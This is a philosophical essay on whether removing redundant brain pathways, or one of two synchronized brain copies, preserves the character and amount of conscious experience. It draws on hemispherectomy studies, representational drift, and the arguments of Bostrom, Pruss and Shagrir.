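Noise makes exact equivalence harder to achieve, because two states of a noisy system are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for all future outputs. Suppose a woman would answer "yes" to some question with a probability of 50% in one brain state and 50.1% in another. These states are not equivalent, even though an examiner who knew the first figure exactly would need about a million trials in the second state for the difference to reach two standard errors. Chalmers argues that noise would swamp very fine differences, which gives the surgeon a reason to ignore this one, but the surgeon would then be merging states that are only nearly equivalent.

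Exact equivalence sorts states into separate groups, but near-equivalence can produce groups that overlap. If states count as the same when their probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, then 50% matches 51%, and 51% matches 52%, but 50% doesn't match 52%. The surgeon has to choose where to divide the states, and different choices can give different smaller machines. The proof that there is only one minimal machine no longer applies.

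Two sets of connections are also not redundant if they produce the same responses now but would produce different ones after the person learns something.

Strict minimization might therefore leave most of a brain's states unmerged. The patient would probably keep her experience, but only because the surgeon had changed so little. To make her brain much smaller, the surgeon would have to merge states that are only approximately equivalent, accepting small changes in behaviour, or remove parts that can no longer affect behaviour.

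Some people come close to having such parts. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between diseased cortex and the rest of the brain, leaving the tissue and its blood supply in place. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025) explains that the disconnected region can be as large as a hemisphere, and that any input it still gets from the outside world comes from the nose. Its states can hardly affect what the patient says or does, so minimization based on behaviour would merge nearly all of them. The isolated cortex produces slow waves like those of sleep even when the patient is awake. This is some evidence that it has no experience, but nobody can confirm that by asking the patient.

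### People with one hemisphere

After a hemispherotomy disconnects one hemisphere, the other continues to support waking consciousness, and patients can report their internal states. Surgeons sometimes remove the diseased hemisphere instead. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. They measured how activity in different regions rose and fell together at rest, and compared the results with those from healthy controls on the same scanner and a reference sample of 1,482 people. The remaining hemisphere had the usual functional networks, with connections as strong as those in the controls, but there was more communication between networks.

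The same pattern can occur after surgery in adulthood. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere following a stroke. Compared with 20 healthy controls, he had more between-network connectivity for all seven networks studied.

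These scans measured activity, not experience. As with anyone else, the evidence that these people are conscious is that they talk, act and describe how they feel. This suggests that a person doesn't need two hemispheres to be conscious. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that we should expect this, because each hemisphere has the hierarchy of areas and the networks that existing theories of consciousness require.

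*Growing up without a right hemisphere* (Smith and Young, 2026) describes a boy who had his right hemisphere removed when he was six months old. His left hemisphere then had years without seizures to take over, but tests at ages six and ten still showed impaired visuospatial ability. In his case, the left hemisphere did not fully replace the right, so we should not infer that the right had been redundant.

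The cases also don't show that losing a hemisphere leaves experience unchanged. People who had the operation as small children can't compare their adult experience with what it would otherwise have been. Adult patients could compare their experience before and after, but they would be relying on memory, and the stroke or epilepsy would also have changed their brains. A single hemisphere still has many overlapping pathways, so someone who thinks such overlap contributes to experience can accept that these people are conscious.

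### Recovery through other pathways

Smaller injuries come closer to removing one pathway while leaving an alternative. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* examines 64 patients with damage to the underside of the visual cortex, which helps people recognize words, objects and faces. Damage on one side impaired recognition or made it less efficient, but it did less harm than the same amount of damage spread over both sides. The paper explains that the healthy side can partly compensate and that damage confined to one side is less likely to disrupt the other side.

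Partial compensation is evidence of overlap, but it also shows that the two sides were not exact spares, since losing an exact spare should not have affected performance. Compensation after childhood surgery is also limited. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* reports that patients who lost part of the visual cortex on one side had difficulty recognizing faces and objects, though as a group they had no specific difficulty with words. Word recognition normally relies mainly on the left side, while face and object recognition depend more on both. Patients with left-sided surgery did worse on visual recognition overall than their controls, perhaps because the right side had to take on extra work.

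Different arrangements of brain tissue can also support language. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes a woman who grew up without her left temporal lobe and speaks both English and Russian. Her fluency doesn't show whether understanding a sentence feels the same to her as it does to other people.

In simulations, researchers can disconnect exactly the pathways they choose. Sajid and colleagues modelled a task in which a person hears a word and repeats it. They expected two lesions together to reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, as happens when a second switch jams in the overlapping lamp circuit. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* followed simulated lesions over 1,000 trials, measuring degeneracy and redundancy as well as correct answers. Degeneracy in the active-inference sense leaves more options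 for relearning, but the paper notes that it can also make the model less certain about what caused its input. The simulations can show how a task survives damage, but they don't measure experience.

### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

A healthy brain also changes which neurons it uses. Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had been trained to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. The neurons gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to most, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) recounts that a decoder trained on one day's recordings did progressively worse on recordings from more distant days.

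*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) lists several ways to measure drift: comparing firing rates across days, tracking each neuron's preferred stimulus, counting neurons that join or leave the active population, or testing an old decoder on new recordings. The changes grow over time while measures of behaviour stay the same. However, *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* (2025) mentions some very stable neurons in the hippocampus, even though many others gain, lose or shift the places they respond to in an unchanging environment.

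The relationships between a population's activity patterns can be more stable than the responses of its individual neurons. Suppose neuron A fires when a mouse turns left and neuron B fires when it turns right, and later they swap. The two patterns are still as different from each other as before, but a decoder fitted before the swap now gets every turn wrong. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), earlier findings within single brain regions are consistent with changes that preserve the geometric relationships between patterns.

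One explanation is that a network has many arrangements that perform a task equally well and keeps moving among them. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) attributes such a proposal to Qin and colleagues, who suggest that noisy learning causes the movement. Another proposal is that the network slowly settles into arrangements with sparser activity. These arrangements need not be redundant states. The mice performed one familiar task, so the experiment did not show that the arrangements would produce identical responses in every other task or learn a new one equally well. Part of the drift may also reflect changes in how an animal samples its surroundings, in which case the brain's inputs differed from day to day.

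A familiar painting seems to look the same from week to week. If human brains drift similarly, this suggests that its look doesn't depend on exactly which neurons are active. This inference goes beyond the experiments, which recorded the behaviour and neural activity of mice, not reports of experience. A person's impression that the painting looks the same also depends on memory, which may have drifted too. The functionalist can argue, as with the brain's ever-changing molecules, that it would be strange if experience constantly shifted without anyone noticing.

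Even if this argument succeeds, drift is not a small-scale version of minimization, because it exchanges one arrangement for another and leaves the brain with many possible arrangements, while the surgeon would leave it with fewer. Someone could consistently hold that experience doesn't depend on which neurons are active at a given time but does depend on how richly the active ones overlap.

### Protection or contribution

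On one view, overlap between pathways only protects experience. A second pathway matters when the first one fails, and until then experience would be the same without it. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, argues that degeneracy makes biological systems more robust and helps them evolve. This would explain why brains have so much degeneracy even if it adds nothing to experience.

Edelman and Tononi's work on consciousness suggests a larger role for degeneracy. They emphasized neural complexity, which is high when specialized parts interact strongly. To calculate it, one divides the system into a group of units and the remainder, finds the mutual information between the two, averages over groups of the same size, and adds up the averages for all sizes up to half the system. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* explains that complexity is low when all the units are independent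 or all are synchronized, and highest in between. According to Kocaoglu and Alexander, more degenerate systems also tend to be more complex. If complexity is part of what makes a system conscious, overlapping pathways could contribute to experience as well as protect it.

The correlation between complexity and consciousness doesn't establish that losing a pathway would change a brain's conscious experience. Complexity might accompany consciousness because conscious brains need to do many things flexibly. Even if consciousness requires some complexity, a brain might have far more than it needs, so losing one pathway would make no difference.

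The two views imply different outcomes when someone silences a pathway that duplicates another's function. Suppose two neurons carry the same random bit, and the rest of the brain needs only one of them. Silencing one neuron reduces the mutual information between them from 1 bit to 0, but the person behaves as before. If overlap only protects experience, she should feel no different, though losing the other neuron would now be more serious. If overlap contributes to experience, hers might become poorer.

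The prediction is less clear if the second pathway is an idle backup. Silencing an inactive pathway would not change a complexity measure based on current activity, so this version of the contribution view would also predict no immediate change. Integrated information theory, by contrast, allows for an immediate change.

The Wada test comes fairly close to such an experiment. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* describes how doctors preparing for epilepsy surgery inject an anaesthetic into an artery that supplies one hemisphere. The other hemisphere stays awake, and the patient can still respond and report what she experiences. Unlike childhood surgery, the test allows a comparison within one person over a short time. But it is meant to show which side supports language and memory, so it does not test whether losing a spare pathway makes experience poorer. The hemispheres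 also do different work, so if a patient reported a change in her experience, the cause could be the loss of an ability that only the anaesthetized side had.

In a better test, researchers would silence a pathway that another pathway could fully replace and ask the person about her experience while the pathway was silent. But this test would face the same difficulty as the planned experiment on silent neurons, because any change she could report would show that the pathway was not strictly redundant.

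Researchers could instead use a brain measure, such as the complexity of the EEG response to a magnetic pulse. Suppose this complexity fell when they silenced the pathway, but the person's reports stayed the same. Someone who thinks overlap contributes to experience could take the fall as evidence that the person lost some experience but couldn't report the loss. Someone who thinks overlap only protects experience could reply that, although the measure tracks consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia, it is also affected by spare capacity that isn't experienced.

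## Duplicated pathways and the amount of experience

Removing a duplicate pathway could reduce the amount of a person's experience without changing how it feels, just as there is less pain when one of two people with the same headache recovers. If a second copy of a brain circuit adds to experience in this way, removing it would cause a loss that nobody could feel or report.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two whole brains are identical down to the last atom and each would be conscious if the other did not exist. He calls the view that there are two qualitatively identical experiences Duplication, and the view that both brains produce a single experience Unification. The dispute is about the number of experiences, not the number of persons, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, and two people might share one.

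### Why identical brains might have two experiences

Bostrom thinks we should reject Unification because of two consequences. First, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we couldn't object to the copying on the grounds that it did. Second, the universe may be infinite, in which case chance processes would almost certainly produce every possible brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, every possible pain would then exist already, and nobody could cause or prevent one.

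He also argues that Unification conflicts with how we use evidence. Physicists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1 K. If the true value is 2.7 K, correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones, which is why a reading of 2.7 K is evidence for that value. But Unification counts each exact kind of experience once, however many observers have it. Correct readings would then be no more common than mistaken ones, and a reading would provide no evidence about the true temperature.

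The ethical argument bases a claim about what exists on what morality seems to need, and a defender of Unification can reject that inference. Duplication doesn't fully solve the problem of the infinite universe either, because adding one pain to infinitely many leaves the total infinite. The argument about evidence doesn't rely on ethics, but it requires some way to compare frequencies among infinitely many observers.

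Bostrom adds that Unification makes what your brain does depend on distant brains. At 10:32 tonight your brain might enter a state that no other brain has ever been in and begin to produce experience, and at 10:34 it might stop because its next states have occurred elsewhere. A defender could answer that you still have an experience at 10:34, and your brain has only stopped adding a new one to the world. This answer makes the view less bizarre, but the view has other odd consequences. *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes three people who are suffering in slightly different ways. On a view like Unification, making their states identical would leave one suffering subject instead of three, so it might even seem right to make the mildest case worse to match the others.

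The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found, imagines two identical brains on an operating table that exchange matter piece by piece until each has all of the other's original matter. You never jump across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Even if Zuboff is right about where you are, this doesn't show that there is only one experience, because there are two brains on the table at every moment and Duplication assigns an experience to each.

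### Removing one of two synchronized copies

Suppose the surgeon's patient has two identical brains. They start in the same state, receive the same signals from her senses and run in step, but only the first controls her muscles. Like the elevator's duplicate record, the second brain adds no reachable states, so the two brains together have the same minimal machine as either one alone.

Merging states doesn't by itself remove the second brain. It disappears because the surgeon has no reason to build the minimal machine twice. On Duplication, the patient had two identical experiences and now has one, so the character of her experience stays the same but its amount halves. On Unification, the two brains produced only one experience, so the amount stays the same too.

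Duplication therefore conflicts with the claim that minimization preserves the amount of experience, even if minimization always preserves the character of that experience. The surgeon could have built one, two or ten copies of the minimal machine, and the state table would be the same. A functionalist can accept this by saying that behaviour, or organization, determines what experiences are like but not how many there are.

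Kanai and Ma seem to need this distinction. Their original proposal ties all the facts about consciousness to a system's possible future behaviour, which is the same for the patient with two brains and the patient with one. But they also count two physically distinct systems with the relevant organization as two instances of the conscious process. The two claims are compatible if we first count the systems and then ask what each one experiences. We then need to know whether the patient's two brains are two systems or parts of one.

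### Where one computer becomes two

Bostrom approaches this by splitting a computer lengthwise. He assumes that some program would be conscious if a computer ran it, and imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs such a program together with a virtual world. Each wire goes through four steps:

1. Signals pass along the wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running down its middle. No current crosses this plane.
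3. A thin sheet of insulation takes the place of the plane.
4. The two halves of the wire move far apart.

The same treatment works for memory registers and logic gates, so the result is two computers running one program each. According to Duplication, there is one experience at the start and two at the end. The doubling must happen at step 3, because imagining a plane at step 2 changes nothing and the halves already work separately by step 4.

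The insulation added at step 3 doesn't change the signals, though, only what would have happened under other conditions. Before, if the upper half of a wire had been blocked, current would have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. Once insulated, the two halves of the computer would operate independently if they received different inputs. Bostrom concludes that something like these counterfactual dependencies determines how many minds there are.

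Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a duplication that can be reversed. Their computer runs on water, with a stream representing 1 and no stream representing 0. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, so that dye added to one side stays there. If each half has its own experience, pressing the button doubles the experience without adding any matter, and pressing it again undoes the doubling. A surgeon could likewise halve the experience of the patient with two brains, without removing a neuron, by joining the brains so thoroughly that they worked as one.

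Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that Unification doesn't avoid such jumps. Suppose the two halves of the water computer begin to differ slightly. If any difference is enough for a second experience, a trivial change creates one. If the difference has to reach a certain size, the jump happens at that threshold. If the second experience arrives gradually, it is unclear which half contributes the extra fraction, since each differs from the other by the same amount.

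### Two implementations or one thicker one

A computer could also be duplicated only in part. Bostrom then asks whether the added circuitry is insulated from the original and extensive enough to produce experience on its own. Suppose an engineer doubles every logic gate but joins the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. There is still one experience, because only single gates are duplicated, and a single gate is far too simple to have an experience. If longer stretches of circuitry are doubled and stay separate for longer, they begin to duplicate fragments of the experience.

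The same test gives different answers for different kinds of majority voting:

| Design | What works separately | Experiences, on Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Every gate doubled, outputs joined at once | Single gates | One |
| A large region doubled for a while | That region | One, plus a copy of a part |
| Two whole copies with shared inputs | Everything inside each copy | Two |
| Three copies of each gate, voting at every step | Single gates | One |
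| Three whole copies, voting only on the final output | Everything before the vote | Three |

If three whole copies compare their states every thousand steps and the majority corrects any copy that disagrees, the number of experiences depends on whether a thousand steps are enough for an experience. So knowing that the copies vote isn't enough to settle the number, which depends on how much each copy does between votes.

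Independence is harder to define than the table suggests. The patient's two brains share her eyes, so nobody can send them different signals that way, but a technician with a probe could change one brain without affecting the other. Whether the brains are independent therefore depends on which interventions count, as does whether two states are redundant. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* discusses a puzzle of Shiller's about computations that take turns on the same hardware. If one processor alternates between two identical programs, each with its own memory, changing one program's memory doesn't affect the other program, but a fault in the processor would disrupt both.

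Suppose a cable cross-connects the two brains and would correct either one if they disagreed, but they never do. By Bostrom's reasoning, the cable can make two minds into one without carrying any signals, which is hard to believe. Kanai and Ma's rule that idle machinery doesn't count would let us ignore the cable. But no current crosses the imaginary plane in the unsplit copper wire either, so if unused connections never matter, an ordinary computer already consists of two separate halves, or ten tenths, depending on where we imagine the planes. A theory that counts experiences therefore has to give some weight to what would have happened in other circumstances. If an idle cable matters less than solid copper, the theory also has to explain why.

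*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes counting operations instead of minds as a way around questions of individual identity. But counting operations can't distinguish one thick implementation from two thin ones, because a computer with two gates at every position performs the same number of gate operations whether or not the pairs are joined.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that two bit-identical instances of a program can differ in whether they are conscious because of how they are embedded in a wider network of causes. On that theory, counting the copies would not give the number of experiences.

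Few pathways in a human brain would pass Bostrom's test. A backup circuit for seeing red, running in step with the original, adds to the amount of experience only if it could produce an experience by itself. If seeing red also requires the rest of the brain, the backup adds nothing. Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems* considers it highly unlikely that many groups of neurons within a brain stand in the right relationships to be conscious on their own. Either hemisphere can support consciousness without the other, but the two normally exchange signals and have different functions. Bostrom notes that even in split-brain patients, we suspect two minds only because the hemispheres seem to have different experiences. Removing a spare pathway from a real brain is therefore unlikely to halve the amount of experience.

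### Unreliable parts and fractions of an experience

Bostrom models leaky insulation between two halves of a computer with devices that let a signal cross with probability P. There is one computer at P = 1 and there are two at P = 0. At values in between, the halves might stay separate for a whole run by chance. If implementing a program requires reliability, and reliability comes in degrees, then perhaps the duplication of an experience also comes in degrees.

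He argues that the same thing can happen in a single computer. If its gates give the right output 99% of the time, a run of 1,000 gate operations has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no errors. If such a run occurs, so that the computer goes through exactly the states that a reliable one would, does it have the experience?

Sometimes the mechanism settles whether the program ran. If each gate has a reliable core that a random device occasionally disables, and no device is triggered, the program ran. If the devices were triggered and produced the right outputs by accident, it did not. For gates that have no reliable core and are entirely probabilistic, Bostrom imagines a series of computers, from fully reliable ones to ones whose outputs are pure chance, that all happen to go through the same states. The fully reliable computers have the experience, and those that run on pure chance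 don't. The experience can't disappear fragment by fragment along the series, because every fragment depends on equally unreliable parts, and a sharp cut-off would be arbitrary. He concludes that the amount of the whole experience declines smoothly as reliability falls, so a computer might have 0.85 of an experience that is no fainter than the original.

He offers no formula for calculating the amount of experience from reliability. He also mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the computer ran the program, but suggests that we could then adopt fractions as a more precise version of our ordinary concept.

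If Bostrom is right, spare parts can affect the amount of experience without adding a second implementation. A majority vote among three copies of a bit makes errors rarer, so a brain built from such triplets would still have one experience, but slightly more of it than a brain with single copies. The surgeon could replace the triplets without reducing the amount of experience by using single parts that are equally reliable.

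Fractional amounts also weaken the argument that experience can't fade as the surgeon merges redundant states one pair at a time. If the patient's experience shrinks only in amount, bright red uniforms look as red as ever to her and what she says about them is true. An opponent of preservation still needs a reason to think that merging reduces the amount. Bostrom's cases provide one when the surgeon removes a copy or makes the parts less reliable, but merging two states of a single reliable machine need not do either.

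### Whether functionalists can count minds

On the Duplication view, two copies of a mind have two experiences. Pruss (2004) argues in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* that functionalists can't get this number. He starts with two identical deterministic minds, A and A*, each made of connected boxes that have inputs, outputs and states. He pairs each box in A with its counterpart in A* and treats the pair as one box. The pair is in a given state when both members are in it. If they ever differ, the pair counts as broken and the whole system as dead. The paired system, A**, has the same organization and history as A, so if anything with the organization of a mind is a mind, A** is a third mind.

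The patient with two brains would therefore have three minds, and removing a brain would leave her with one, a loss of two-thirds.

A natural objection is that A** can't be a further mind because it contains A. Pruss answers by imagining a tiny conscious person who replaces a small part of someone's brain and reliably does its job. Both have minds, though one is inside the other. Another objection is that A and A* don't form a single system. Pruss replies by tying their inputs together and their outputs together, so that both always see and do the same things. He thinks this obviously doesn't create a third mind, but that a functionalist has no good way to deny that the result is a single system.

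A functionalist can resist by counting only minds that are independent of each other. A could change while A* stayed the same, but nothing could change A** without changing at least one of them. The tiny person still counts, since he can daydream while he works. But the functionalist then has to give up the simple rule that anything with the right organization is a further mind. Integrated information theory already rejects that rule. A** divides into A and A* without any loss of integrated information, so under the theory it isn't conscious.

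Pruss also has a gradual version, in which he doubles each chip and wire of an electronic mind and cuts the solder joints between the two sets one by one. He asks how many cuts it takes to make two minds, and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. He rules out a partial mind because the new one either thinks the same sophisticated thoughts as the original or doesn't think at all. If we apply Bostrom's distinctions, cutting the joints one at a time would duplicate fragments of the experience before the whole, so no single cut has to create a complete second mind. An experience could also be complete in quality but fractional in amount.

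The functionalist could instead say that A, A* and A** are one mind. Pruss objects that A and A* might begin to think differently tomorrow. If they are the same mind today, and each remains the mind it was, they would still be the same mind then. This is a good objection to the claim that there is one mind, but Unification is only the claim that there is one experience, which two minds could share until they diverged.

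Pruss acknowledges that his argument covers only deterministic systems. If two paired boxes make random choices independently, their choices will sometimes differ and break the pair, so A** doesn't have the same transition probabilities as A. Brains are noisy, so the third mind may not arise in the patient's case.

Shagrir argues that two minds could even share gates. He describes a gate with three voltage levels whose output is the lower of its two inputs. It is an AND gate whether only the high level counts as 1 or the middle level does too. When both inputs are at the middle level, the gate computes "0 and 0 gives 0" on the first reading and "1 and 1 gives 1" on the second. A machine made of such gates could implement the same mind twice in different states, so that one sees a red ball and the other a blue one.

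Chalmers accepted in 1996 that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, and Shagrir notes that Chalmers doesn't find this very troubling. Shagrir does find it troubling, and argues that the extra minds would be deluded and have no effects, and that this makes it less plausible that the right computation is enough for a mind.

Three levels are not enough for his example, because a NOT gate whose input was at the middle level would have to produce a high output on one reading and a low output on the other. Four levels are enough, because each wire can then carry any pair of bits, one for each mind. If the two minds are always in the same state, however, only two of the four levels ever occur. Rebuilding the machine with ordinary two-level gates would then change nothing that happens in it, but if the two minds had two experiences, one would be gone. Here too, the number of experiences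 would depend on possibilities that the machine never uses.

### Whether an amount of experience means anything

Bostrom argues that the choice between one experience and two has consequences, in reply to philosophers who suspect it is a matter of words. Someone deciding whether to copy a brain in pain can't settle the question by choosing a definition, because the copy either adds suffering or doesn't. This is a good defence of counting experiences in whole numbers, but it is less clear what 0.85 of a pain would be. Bostrom compares the amount of experience to length, which also varies continuously, and points out that the physical basis of the experience changes gradually.

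Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, defend in-between numbers in a different way. They argue that if two conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject, there must be a stage at which the number of subjects is neither one nor two, unless some tiny connection suddenly turns two subjects into one. At that stage, the number might have a definite value between one and two, or it might be indeterminate. They grant that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

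Some object that nobody can imagine being a fraction of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because it asks for the one definite thing it is like to be something for which there is no such thing. This reply fits their own cases better than Bostrom's. His fractional pain feels exactly like a whole one, so it isn't hard to imagine how it feels, but it is hard to say what there is less of.

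He answers this when he considers a pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 without feeling any different. He says there is less pain in the same sense as when only one subject has a pain that two subjects had before. The reply also explains why nobody could detect the change by introspection. The patient with two brains can't tell whether there is a second experience like hers, just as a woman with a headache can't tell how many other people have one just like it.

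Undetectability is therefore no objection to Duplication. Removing one of two synchronized brains would still satisfy a defender of preservation who only wants the patient's life to feel the same to her, but it may not preserve all the experience there was. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that reducing the number of conscious entities might be wrong for the same reasons as killing. If so, the surgeon should hesitate to remove the second brain, even though the patient would never notice the loss.
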